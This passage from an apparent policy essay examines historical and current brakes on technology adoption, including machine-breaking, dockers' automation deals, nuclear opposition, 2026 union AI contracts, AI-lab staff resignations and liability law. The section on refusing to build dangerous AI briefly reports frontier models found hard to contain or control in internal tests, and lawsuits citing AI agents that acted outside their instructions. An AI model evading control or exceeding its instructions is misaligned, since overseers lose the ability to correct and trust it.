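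By this method, one extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple regressions. The larger figure probably overstates the effect of a single machine. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had advertisements mentioning one, so each machine in the data may stand for about nine real ones. The evidence that machines caused riots is considerably stronger than the estimate of how many riots each one caused.

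The effect also depended on whether labourers had another source of income, because a threshing machine did more harm to those who had none. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. Caprettini and Voth call this result suggestive, because the soil method loses its power when they split the sample. It fits their finding that machines provoked more unrest where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families had kept animals.

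Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 before the army restored order. Caprettini and Voth report 252 death sentences from a special commission, but Griffin counts 227 at the special commissions, so the higher figure probably includes other courts. Across all the affected counties, the authorities executed 19 people and transported 505 to Australia.

Despite the repression, the riots seem to have slowed the machines' return, though it is less clear for how long. *Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 working paper by Caprettini and Voth, claimed in its abstract that adoption and patenting slowed "for decades" in riot areas. It is better not to rely on that claim, because the published article omits it. Griffin's evidence supports a shorter delay. In many districts, threshing machines did not come back into general use until the start of the 1840s, and farmers who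 repaired or replaced them risked having their property burned.

The labourers' power came from the threat of fire, which worked whether or not a farmer needed their labour. Some Wiltshire farmers also helped them by putting out their own machines for the crowd to destroy. Magistrates in several places were advising farmers to stop using the machines, until the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, told magistrates to protect machines like any other property. Hobsbawm considers the Swing riots perhaps the most effective machine-breaking of all, but says nobody can separate the labourers' contribution from that of employers who never much wanted the machines. Handloom weavers had already smashed about 1,000 power looms in Lancashire in 1826, but Mokyr says this did not slow the power loom's spread at all. Cotton manufacturers probably had more to gain from their machines than farmers did, particularly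 when farm labour was cheap.

### Paying for consent on the Pacific docks

Mokyr treats resistance like this as rational. A weaver who has spent twenty years learning a skill loses most of its value when a machine makes the skill unnecessary, and the fact that his children may do better doesn't make up for his loss. The winners could in principle pay the losers and still come out ahead, but they rarely do so directly because it is hard to identify the losers, measure their losses and get all the winners to contribute.

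American dockers got such a payment in 1960, as Marc Levinson recounts in *The Box* (2006), a history of the shipping container. For years the dockers' union on the Pacific coast, led by Harry Bridges, had protected jobs with rules on the size of work gangs and the handling of cargo. Containers threatened most of that work. That October the union signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the employers' association. The agreement gave shipping companies wide freedom to introduce new methods, and in return they agreed to pay about $5 million a year, for a total of $29 million over five and a half years.

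The money funded guaranteed weekly earnings and payments to men who retired. A docker who left at 65 after 25 years' service received $7,920. Employers also promised not to lay off fully registered dockers because of the new methods. Casual and partially registered workers had no such guarantee, although containers threatened their work too.

The union could get this price because its contract covered the entire coast, so a shipping company could not avoid a strike in San Francisco by unloading in Seattle. A cloth merchant, by contrast, could avoid a guild by buying from the next town. But the union had power only while employers needed dockers, and its leaders sold their consent while it was still valuable.

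The dockers still had leverage after the sale. Mechanisation had reduced the number of workers needed per tonne of cargo, but those who remained could still stop the ships. In 1971 and 1972 they struck for a total of 134 days, partly over who would pack and unpack containers.

### Nuclear power

Civil nuclear power met a different kind of opposition, mostly from people outside the industry. Mokyr observes that people have no good way to vote against a technology in the market. A family that dislikes nuclear power may be able to buy other electricity, but it cannot stop its neighbours from buying nuclear power or remove a nearby reactor. Opponents therefore try to move the decision out of the market.

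Mokyr expresses this as a weighted sum. With simpler letters than his, it is

G = m·M + d·D + (1 − m − d)·V

G is society's decision on whether to adopt a technology. M is what the market would choose, D is what a smaller body with the power to decide would choose, and V is the result of a popular vote. Mokyr's examples of such bodies include parliaments, courts, expert panels and violent mobs. The weights m and d can be read as the shares of cases settled by the market and by these bodies. Much of the political struggle over technology concerns the weights, because each side prefers the method that favours it.

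Opponents of nuclear power helped keep even finished plants out of commercial operation. In 1971 a US federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission must weigh environmental effects before licensing a reactor, which gave critics new grounds for challenge. On Long Island, an electricity company built the Shoreham plant at a cost of more than $5 billion, but Suffolk County refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The company eventually agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar, and the plant never operated commercially. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, but 50.5% of voters opposed opening it in a November 1978 referendum, and it has never run.

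None of these opponents had to be useful to the nuclear industry.

But opposition was only one reason for the slowdown. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but very few after 1974, well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected, and high interest rates made long construction projects very expensive. Licensing delays and new safety requirements added to already rising costs. France also faced protests, but it made its main decisions centrally and went on to generate about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power.

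Nuclear licensing was a brake that responded to harm, but not in proportion to it. After Three Mile Island, the US regulator paused new operating licences for about a year and ordered changes at plants across the country. Germany closed eight reactors soon after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 and the last three in 2023. The German phase-out overshot, because more dangerous coal plants replaced the reactors. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that it caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly from the coal plants' air pollution.

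### When the barriers break

Mokyr thinks that some resistance can be useful. Asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer probably did more harm than good, and stronger opposition might have limited the damage. Even useful inventions can arrive too quickly. American aircraft makers changed their designs so often after the First World War that they probably delayed the cheap, standard aeroplane that would have made flying affordable.

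Mokyr explains why some resistance is necessary with a comparison from Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace likened selection to the governor on a steam engine, which automatically corrects deviations in the engine's speed. Most mutations and most new technical ideas are harmful, so a system that accepted them all would fall into chaos. The governor, like the thermostat, is an appealing model for a social brake.

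But the guilds tried to stop technological change altogether, whereas a governor only keeps an engine at a steady speed. Mokyr warns that when the defenders of existing technology control the rules, change may stop for a long time and then come rapidly once their barriers fall. He sees the British Industrial Revolution as one such burst.

The other cases support him only in part. An 1816 petition said that Trowbridge, a Wiltshire cloth town, had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war but that their use was now "Increasing Every Day". But threshing machines returned slowly after the Swing riots. Adoption is most likely to surge after a barrier falls if the technology kept improving while the barrier stood, because people then have more to gain from it. AI fits that description better than threshing machines did. If a licensing rule kept AI out of a profession for five years and then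 collapsed, firms could adopt five years of progress at once.

The historical record also makes resistance look weaker than it was, because inventions that opponents stopped at the start leave fewer traces than machines that eventually spread. Mokyr asks whether airships or steam cars might have succeeded if people had kept developing them, and admits that nobody can know.

### Replacing workers and assisting them

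In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey separates technologies that replace workers from those that enable them to do more. The power loom replaced handloom weavers, whereas the telescope made astronomers more productive. Frey argues that workers accept enabling technologies and resist replacing ones, especially when they cannot soon find equally good work. British wages grew slowly during the early decades of industrialisation, which gave displaced workers good reason to object. For much of the twentieth century, new machinery came with better-paid jobs, so most workers had little reason to fight it.

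Workers at the time drew similar distinctions. Hobsbawm notes that the Lancashire rioters of 1778 to 1780 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which people could use at home, and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories. British printers accepted the power press after 1815 with little trouble but fought the later mechanisation of typesetting, which threatened their skilled jobs.

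The distinction is harder to apply when a tool helps one person and harms another. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Michael Osborne expect generative AI to make work such as writing easier for less skilled people, much as satellite navigation and ride-hailing apps let ordinary drivers compete with experienced taxi drivers. The newcomers benefit, but the experts face more competition and possibly lower pay. A tool that helps workers can also come to replace them. An AI system that suggests lines of code makes a programmer more productive, but a later version may write the entire program.

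In *How Progress Ends* (2025), Frey argues that decentralised societies are better at discovering new technologies and centralised ones at scaling up those that already work. Progress stalls, he says, when institutions fail to adjust or established interests protect themselves from challengers. On this view, the most effective resistance to AI may come from incumbent firms and professional bodies with political influence, as the most effective resistance to earlier machines came from guilds. Such groups can protect a market for a long time, but they have little reason to distinguish dangerous uses of AI from those that merely threaten their profits.

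### What carries over to AI

Competition is likely to weaken local restrictions on AI at least as much as it weakened the guilds. Town officials could see whether someone was using a banned loom, but a firm in a country that restricts AI can buy finished legal or accounting work from abroad, and its customers may never learn how much of it a machine did. The guilds' experience suggests that a restriction lasts longer when it covers the whole market, as the Pacific dockers' contract did.

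Today's unions could seek payments like those in the dock agreement, but they would have to do so while employers still need their members' consent, before AI can do the work without them. Resistance through law or votes does not have this deadline, but it depends on the state remaining accountable to its citizens even if it needs fewer of them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

The largest difference is that earlier machines left plenty of other work for people. A displaced thresher could move to a mill town, where the growing mills needed workers. That demand for labour eased the hardship of mechanisation and later helped give factory workers the power to strike. If AI can do both the old jobs and the new ones, displaced workers will have neither other work to move to nor the bargaining power that came with it.

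Caprettini and Voth's results suggest that unrest would be more likely if displaced workers had nowhere else to go, since machines provoked the most riots where labourers had few alternatives. But unrest doesn't always slow adoption. The Swing labourers could slow the spread of threshing machines because the machines stood in barns that could be burned, and because many farmers were half-hearted about using them. AI runs in guarded data centres that may be in another country, and many of the firms adopting it are eager to use it.

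## Assessing workers' power to refuse

Workers who cannot reach the machines can still refuse to work. Of the five brakes, refusal depends most directly on employers needing people.

### What a strike costs an employer

A strike works when holding out would cost the employer more than giving in. Suppose a firm's normal output is worth v a day after the cost of materials. During a strike, a share s of that output continues without the strikers, and the firm saves their wages, w. Its net daily loss is

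(1 − s)·v − w

Multiplying this by the number of days the strikers can afford to go without pay gives the most they can win, which is the upper limit of the brake's strength.

A hypothetical firm produces output worth $10 million a day. Its workers earn $2 million a day in total and can sustain a strike for 30 days. They want a guarantee that AI won't replace them, which would cost the firm $60 million.

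| Share of output that survives the strike | Employer's net daily loss | Days until the strike costs $60 million | Most a 30-day strike can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7 million | about 9 | $210 million |
| 50% | $3 million | 20 | $90 million |
| 90% | none (it saves $1 million) | never | nothing |

The employer breaks even when 80% of output continues during the strike, so the strikers lose all their power well before machines can do everything. The last row is a little misleading, because a firm whose machines could do 90% of the work would probably have cut its staff already. If the strikers' wages had fallen to $0.5 million a day, the firm would lose $0.5 million a day. The strike would then take 120 days to cost the firm $60 million, and a 30-day strike could win at most $15 million.

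Real disputes are more complicated. Stockpiles limit an employer's losses in the first days of a strike, customers who leave may never return, and some employers will accept a loss to discourage the next strike. Many disputes end before anyone walks out because both sides can estimate what a stoppage would cost. But in all these cases, the workers' position weakens as s rises.

Workers have the most leverage before automation, as the Pacific dockers recognised in 1960, but the threat still seems remote then and many union members would rather have a pay rise than a guarantee. A firm that expects AI to improve has reason to wait, since it can refuse a guarantee now and expect a weaker union at the next round of talks.

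The share of output that survives a strike can differ from the share of jobs that AI can do. Suppose AI takes over nine-tenths of the jobs in the example, but nothing can leave the factory without the remaining workers. If they earn $0.2 million a day, a strike costs the firm $9.8 million a day, and the total passes $60 million within a week. Automation can give the remaining workers more power until the firm automates their step too.

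The 2026 pay dispute at Samsung Electronics shows how much such workers can win. Demand for chips for AI data centres pushed the company's operating profit up by roughly 750% in the first quarter of 2026. Its union grew from about 6,300 members in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026 (JURIST, *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union*, 2026). The union called a general strike for 22 May. South Korea's labour minister joined the talks in person, and the two sides reached a deal eight hours before the deadline. The deal made about 78,000 employees eligible for bonuses of roughly $370,000 each (Sobhan, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*, 2026).

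The deal favoured the semiconductor divisions so heavily that a smaller union of consumer electronics workers asked a court to block it. It also gave the chip workers a reason to want more AI, because their bonuses depend on profits from it. Such leverage does little to slow adoption if the workers who hold it gain from AI's growth.

### What unions have won

Hyundai Motor's dispute in 2026 tested whether workers can bargain over robots before they arrive. The carmaker plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at a plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and at other factories later. In a January statement, the South Korean union warned that "not a single robot" could enter its workplaces without an agreement (The Korea Times, *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment*, 2026). In June, more than 86% of its roughly 40,000 members voted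 for a walkout. Their demands included guaranteed employment as AI arrived and a bonus worth 30% of the previous year's net profit (Lee, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, 2026).

The workers struck for 60 hours, including their first full-day walkout in a decade. Because the factories run two shifts, this stopped production for about 120 hours and left some 55,200 vehicles unbuilt. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) puts lost sales at more than 1 trillion won, while industry estimates in The Investor exceed 2.3 trillion won.

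The strike led the company to raise the monthly base pay increase it offered from 89,000 won to 100,000, although the union had asked for 149,600. The company also agreed to hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028. The union won much less on robots. Both sides declared robotics and "physical AI" essential to the company's survival, and the company promised to share information and manage the transition jointly. The reported terms include neither a veto over robots nor a guarantee of employment. Members approved the deal on 31 August with 61.55% in favour (Choi, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*).

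Comparing the cost of the strike with the cost of the demands helps explain this result. The bonus demand alone would have cost more than 3 trillion won, whereas the strike cost at most about 2.3 trillion in sales and considerably less in profit. A lasting job guarantee could have cost even more, because it would have removed much of the saving from the robots. Bargaining early gives workers more leverage, but it may not give them enough. Although these workers could still stop nearly all production, a strike of this length could not have forced the company to give up its plans. A strike in Ulsan also cannot stop Hyundai from testing the robots in Georgia first.

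Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts won firmer terms. They struck for three days in October 2024 and returned to work with a promised 62% pay rise over six years, leaving automation for further talks. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA members ratify 6 year contract with accommodations for technology*, but it settled for less. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that employers may not install equipment "devoid of human interaction" and need the union's agreement or an arbitrator's decision to introduce any other new technology. They must also add one job for every semi-automated crane, including those already in place.

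This clause slows automation without preventing it. In New Jersey, one operator watching a video feed can already handle several semi-automated cranes, and the additional jobs there will be in maintenance. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 such cranes to its existing 116. Labor Notes also reports that port employers want automated equipment partly to reduce the effect of strikes. If they succeed, the cranes the union accepted in this contract will weaken its position in negotiations for the next one.

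In Hollywood, writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and actors for 118, partly over AI. The writers' agreement stopped studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. The 2026 contract keeps those protections, according to a summary by the writers' union, the WGA. Studios must now also notify the union if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss payment but isn't guaranteed any.

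The actors' 2023 contract had a loophole that weakened their power to strike. If an actor had consented before a strike to the use of a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of a real performer, the producer could keep using it during the strike, according to *Contract Bulletin A.I. Digital Replicas*, guidance from the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. The 2026 agreement closes most of this gap. Producers may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). In the strike calculation, such a rule limits s, the share of output that continues during a strike. However, actors usually strike after their contract has expired, so the rule's effect depends largely on whether it still binds the studios then.

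It was harder to agree on terms for synthetic performers, which AI generates without copying any recognisable person. The union had expected to propose that studios pay into a fund whatever a human would have earned for the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called this "Tilly Tax", nicknamed after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, a nonstarter. Instead, a producer who wants a synthetic in a human role must notify the union, bargain with it and show that the synthetic brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a digital replica. If they disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than the wages the producer avoided.

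The two sides never defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty is a deterrent, and he expects each case to take about a month. A month's delay would seriously inconvenience a producer filling one role on a tight schedule. It would matter less to a studio that planned an entire series around synthetic characters and could begin the talks early.

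A contract clause on AI gives workers little power if the employer can ignore it. The clearest evidence on enforcement comes from the news company Politico. Its journalists' first contract, ratified in 2024, requires 60 days' notice and bargaining before management introduces AI tools that materially affect their jobs. It also requires human oversight of AI in newsgathering. Management launched two tools without meeting these conditions. One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention on the homepage without human editing, and the other wrote 500-word reports for subscribers that contained "glaring errors". An arbitrator ruled for the journalists in November 2025, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). In May 2026 the company agreed to close both tools, as NewsGuild announced in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

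Fewer than 300 journalists thus forced their employer to withdraw two products without a strike. They also caught errors that management had left uncorrected. But the remedy came about 21 months after the August 2024 convention, which is too slow for a simple brake on a problem that doubles every year. Later cases may go faster now that there is a precedent.

A contract can preserve workers' leverage after their employer stops needing them, because an arbitrator can enforce its terms even if a strike would no longer hurt the employer. That protection ends when the contract expires. In 2030, the writers' agreement expires on 1 May, the actors' on 30 June and the dockworkers' on 30 September, so all three unions will have to renegotiate within five months of one another. By then, four more years of AI progress may have weakened their bargaining power.

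Low union membership also limits workers' power to refuse. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so most have no AI clause to enforce. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief produced with the research arm of the main US union federation, recommends laws that would make organising easier. It argues that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs, which the Politico case supports. Even with more members, though, unions would have to agree on what to ask for.

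### Why American unions are divided

In the United States, some of the workers with the most power to slow AI are making a good living building its data centres. Private non-residential construction outside data centres fell by nearly 8% in the year to June 2026, while spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, describes the effect on electricians in Northern Virginia, whose union branch has taken on hundreds of apprentices. Building work pays well by the hour but is often irregular, so a long run of large projects is especially valuable.

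In return, the building unions have given the industry political support and have led the fight against state and national moratoriums on data centres. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and, in April, a labour agreement for a data centre campus in Michigan.

The American Federation of Teachers cooperates differently, by working with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train schoolteachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at the event where Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill for a national moratorium, but has said the union does not support one.

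Office workers have more to fear from the AI that data centres run. In August 2026 Don Slaiman of the Virginia electricians' branch argued in the *New York Times* that the public should support data centres if it wanted to keep its online services. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the *Guardian* that unions should jointly oppose data centres because of the technology they make possible. Mills Rodrigo reports that this split has made national labour leaders reluctant to join the popular campaign against data centres.

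Each union is serving its own members fairly sensibly. Electricians can delay a data centre by refusing to wire it, but they would lose work now to protect the later jobs of others, such as office workers, who have good reason to object but cannot stop construction. US law makes it harder for the two groups to act together, because since 1947 it has largely banned secondary boycotts, in which workers put pressure on one company to help people in a dispute with another. Electricians also lose their leverage over a site soon after they finish building it. If construction slows, they may become more willing to oppose AI at the same time as they lose the power to obstruct it.

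### Jobs that people want humans to do

Some workers may keep their bargaining power even after AI can do their jobs, because customers would refuse the substitute. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to identify these jobs. For a 2025 working paper, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, first with AI's current abilities in mind and then imagining an AI that could outperform people at lower cost. They also developed a moral repugnance scale to measure whether people thought using AI in a job was wrong regardless of its benefits.

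With the AI available at the time, participants supported automating 30% of the occupations. When they imagined better and cheaper AI, they supported automating 58%. Most of the objections therefore concerned performance, and they faded for jobs such as clerk, transport planner and data entry worker. Such resistance is not a brake, because it weakens as AI improves, and would even if adoption were speeding up.

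A small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, remained off-limits however well the AI performed. The remaining 42% cannot all be counted as principled refusals, because support can fall short for other reasons. Friis and Riley also found jobs, such as school psychologist and fraud examiner, where moral objections could block a capable AI. In others, such as cashier, people were ready for automation before the technology could do the job.

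The survey measured what people said about a hypothetical machine. A parent who rejects an AI childminder in principle might reconsider if a human childminder cost three times as much. And many jobs have no customer who can refuse. Someone who wants a human fraud examiner, for example, will seldom know whether a person or a machine examined her account. But where customers can see the difference and insist on a person, s stays low and a strike still works. Childcare workers and therapists may therefore keep their leverage longer than better-paid professionals whose clients see only the finished document.

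### Refusing to build dangerous AI

People also refuse work because they think it is dangerous, regardless of how it affects their jobs. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, list employee resistance among dozens of reasons why organisations abandon AI systems, such as high costs and missing data. In the real cases they studied, the deciding reasons often had nothing to do with ethics.

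Such refusals became prominent at the leading AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

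Many employees who stayed were worried too. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release to the public. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

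These employees are hard to replace as a source of early warning, because they see a model's behaviour before customers or regulators do and can respond very quickly. They have much less power alone than together, because a rich company can usually replace one person, and a single resignation matters mainly as a warning. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within days. But they were defending the company's leadership and, for many, the value of their shares. A joint refusal to work on an unsafe model would put that value at risk, and the Axios report suggests that staff disagree about whether to stop.

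Automation threatens this check in the same way it threatens a strike. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Longer projects still depend on people to choose the questions and judge the results, so the 46% figure does not measure how much of the company's research could continue during a walkout. But the number of researchers who would have to leave to stop a project is probably rising. If AI came to do most of the research, even a mass resignation might delay a company by only a few weeks.

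Unlike a walkout, a warning can be effective even if the company does not need the person who gives it. Robinson's account of OpenAI is credible because he was there, and it would be just as credible if a model could have written the safety reports. As AI takes over more experiments, fewer people will see the results first-hand, and a worrying result may reach nobody who is willing to resign over it.

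Staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Doing so would protect the public from some misuse, but almost no one but employees would be able to notice a problem. Meanwhile, the models could speed up the research that makes those employees less necessary. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The obvious objection to Bengio's advice is that it removes the employees most willing to oppose a risky release. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 senior researchers would vote against such a release, and that the company picks a random panel of three for each review. The chance that the panel includes at least one objector is about 49%. If 15 of the 20 resign and the company replaces them with people who would approve, the chance falls to about 14%. Researchers can be concerned about AI and still stay.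 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of human extinction from AI above 10% within a decade, though he considers current models low-risk.

This argument holds only if objectors inside the company have some power over the decision. If the review is only advisory, the company can hear all 20 objections and release the model anyway, while the objectors' own work helps to build the next one. They may also find it harder to speak publicly while employed there. Someone who can block a release has a strong reason to stay, but the case for leaving is better for those who mainly speed up research. The longer they wait, the less their departure will slow the company, because AI will learn to do more of the research tasks.

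## Assessing liability and insurance

Liability avoids the main weakness of a strike, because an injured person can sue whether or not anyone needs her labour. Courts enforce it, and firms bear it as a cost. Automation changes how often those who cause harm bear that cost. It can even reverse the pressure by making firms liable for not using AI.

### What a firm expects to pay

A firm that is deciding whether to deploy an AI system can compare its gain with its expected bill for damages:

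expected bill = p × q × L

Suppose a system would earn a firm $10 million a year but has a 1% chance each year (p) of causing a $2 billion loss (L), and victims would have a 30% chance (q) of making the firm pay for it. The expected harm is $20 million a year, twice the gain. But the firm would expect to pay only $6 million a year, so it deploys the system.

A firm with assets of $500 million cannot lose more than that, which cuts its expected bill to $1.5 million. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it could not pay what a court might award. Even if its victims were certain to win, its expected bill would be $5 million, well below the gain.

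Two reforms could raise these bills. Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Suppose this raises the chance of paying to 90%. Compulsory insurance makes the firm buy cover for the whole $2 billion, and an insurer will charge at least what it expects to pay out.

| Rule | Yearly bill, firm that could pay $2 billion | Yearly bill, firm with $500 million |
|---|---|---|
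| Victims must prove fault | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| Strict liability | $18 million | $4.5 million |
| Victims must prove fault, with compulsory insurance | $6 million | $6 million |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | $18 million | $18 million |

Only a bill above $10 million stops the deployment. Strict liability is enough for the rich firm, but the poorer one needs both reforms.

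The firm might also make the system safer. If testing that cost $4 million a year cut the chance of harm to 0.25%, the premium under both reforms would fall from $18 million to $4.5 million, and the firm would still make $1.5 million a year. The brake would then have stopped the dangerous version while allowing a safer one. But this works only if the insurer notices the testing and lowers the premium. Otherwise insurance creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the usual remedies, including inspections, premiums matched to each customer's risk, and making customers pay part of any loss.

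Few firms make this calculation so precisely, and many hold back because of a vaguer fear. *Are Humans the Greatest Bottleneck to AI Progress?* (2025), an opinion piece from the Washington think tank AEI, complains that American companies employ more than 140,000 in-house lawyers whose first question about AI is what could go wrong. Their caution allows liability to slow adoption before anyone is hurt, which is valuable in a brake. But a lawyer who is nervous about all AI will also delay harmless uses.

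### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the American law. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, that the connection was close enough for the law to recognise, and that there was a loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test of reasonable care, under which a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If $4 million of testing would prevent $15 million of expected harm, skipping it would be negligent.

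Under negligence, a firm that did the testing would usually owe nothing for the remaining $5 million of expected harm. If a hundred firms did the same, victims would bear $500 million of harm a year, although no firm had been careless. Under strict liability, the firms would pay for that harm too, so their combined bill would grow with the amount of AI in use. Strict liability therefore gives firms a reason to limit how much AI they use, in addition to the reason to be careful that negligence already gives them.

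Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. It is often strict, but the claimant still has to prove a defect. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) explains the two tests Florida courts use. A product is defective under the first if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The second test brings back much of the argument about reasonable care that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

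### Chatbots and driver assistance in American courts

The best-known verdict so far concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. In April 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for his dropped phone. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The damages against Tesla came to $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, not compensate a victim. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed.

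The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which filed a brief supporting the appeal, calls such awards an "innovation tax". It argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding others. The claimants had faulted the car for lacking limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber has a fair point about the braking, which can also stop a car for a hazard that isn't there and cause a collision behind it. Its argument is weaker on the other two features, which Cadillac's Super Cruise system had offered since 2017.

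The verdict came more than six years after the crash. If a problem doubles every year, a brake must take effect within about 17 months to contain it, so a verdict that slow comes too late. Liability therefore works only if firms act on the prospect of a verdict, and a few large awards may be needed before they take that prospect seriously.

Chatbot cases are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. More families have sued since, and according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, they were still finding out in December whether the law can hold the company responsible.

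How hard it is to hold a chatbot company liable depends largely on whether the chatbot counts as a product. If it does, claimants can use the well-developed law on design defects and need not prove that the company was careless, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains in discussing an earlier case against Character.AI. Claimants face a harder task if the chatbot is a service or a form of expression. Lawyers are hedging by pleading both strict product liability and negligence, as Adam Raine's parents did in the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*.

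State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The October suits mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming that its products were safe. A state can bring such a claim even when no individual has lost enough to make a private lawsuit worthwhile. The suits also cite OpenAI's admissions about AI agents that acted outside their instructions, and Iowa has added a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

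To show that OpenAI knew of the dangers, the attorneys general rely partly on whistleblowers, whom automation inside such companies would make scarcer.

### Europe's revised product law

The European Union has settled by legislation several questions that American courts are still deciding. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. A manufacturer that still controls its software can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

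The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that her case is plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. These rules raise q in the expected-damages formula.

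The law still has wide gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. If an AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person cannot claim under this law. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence could matter a great deal for AI models, because their makers often learn what the models can do only after release.

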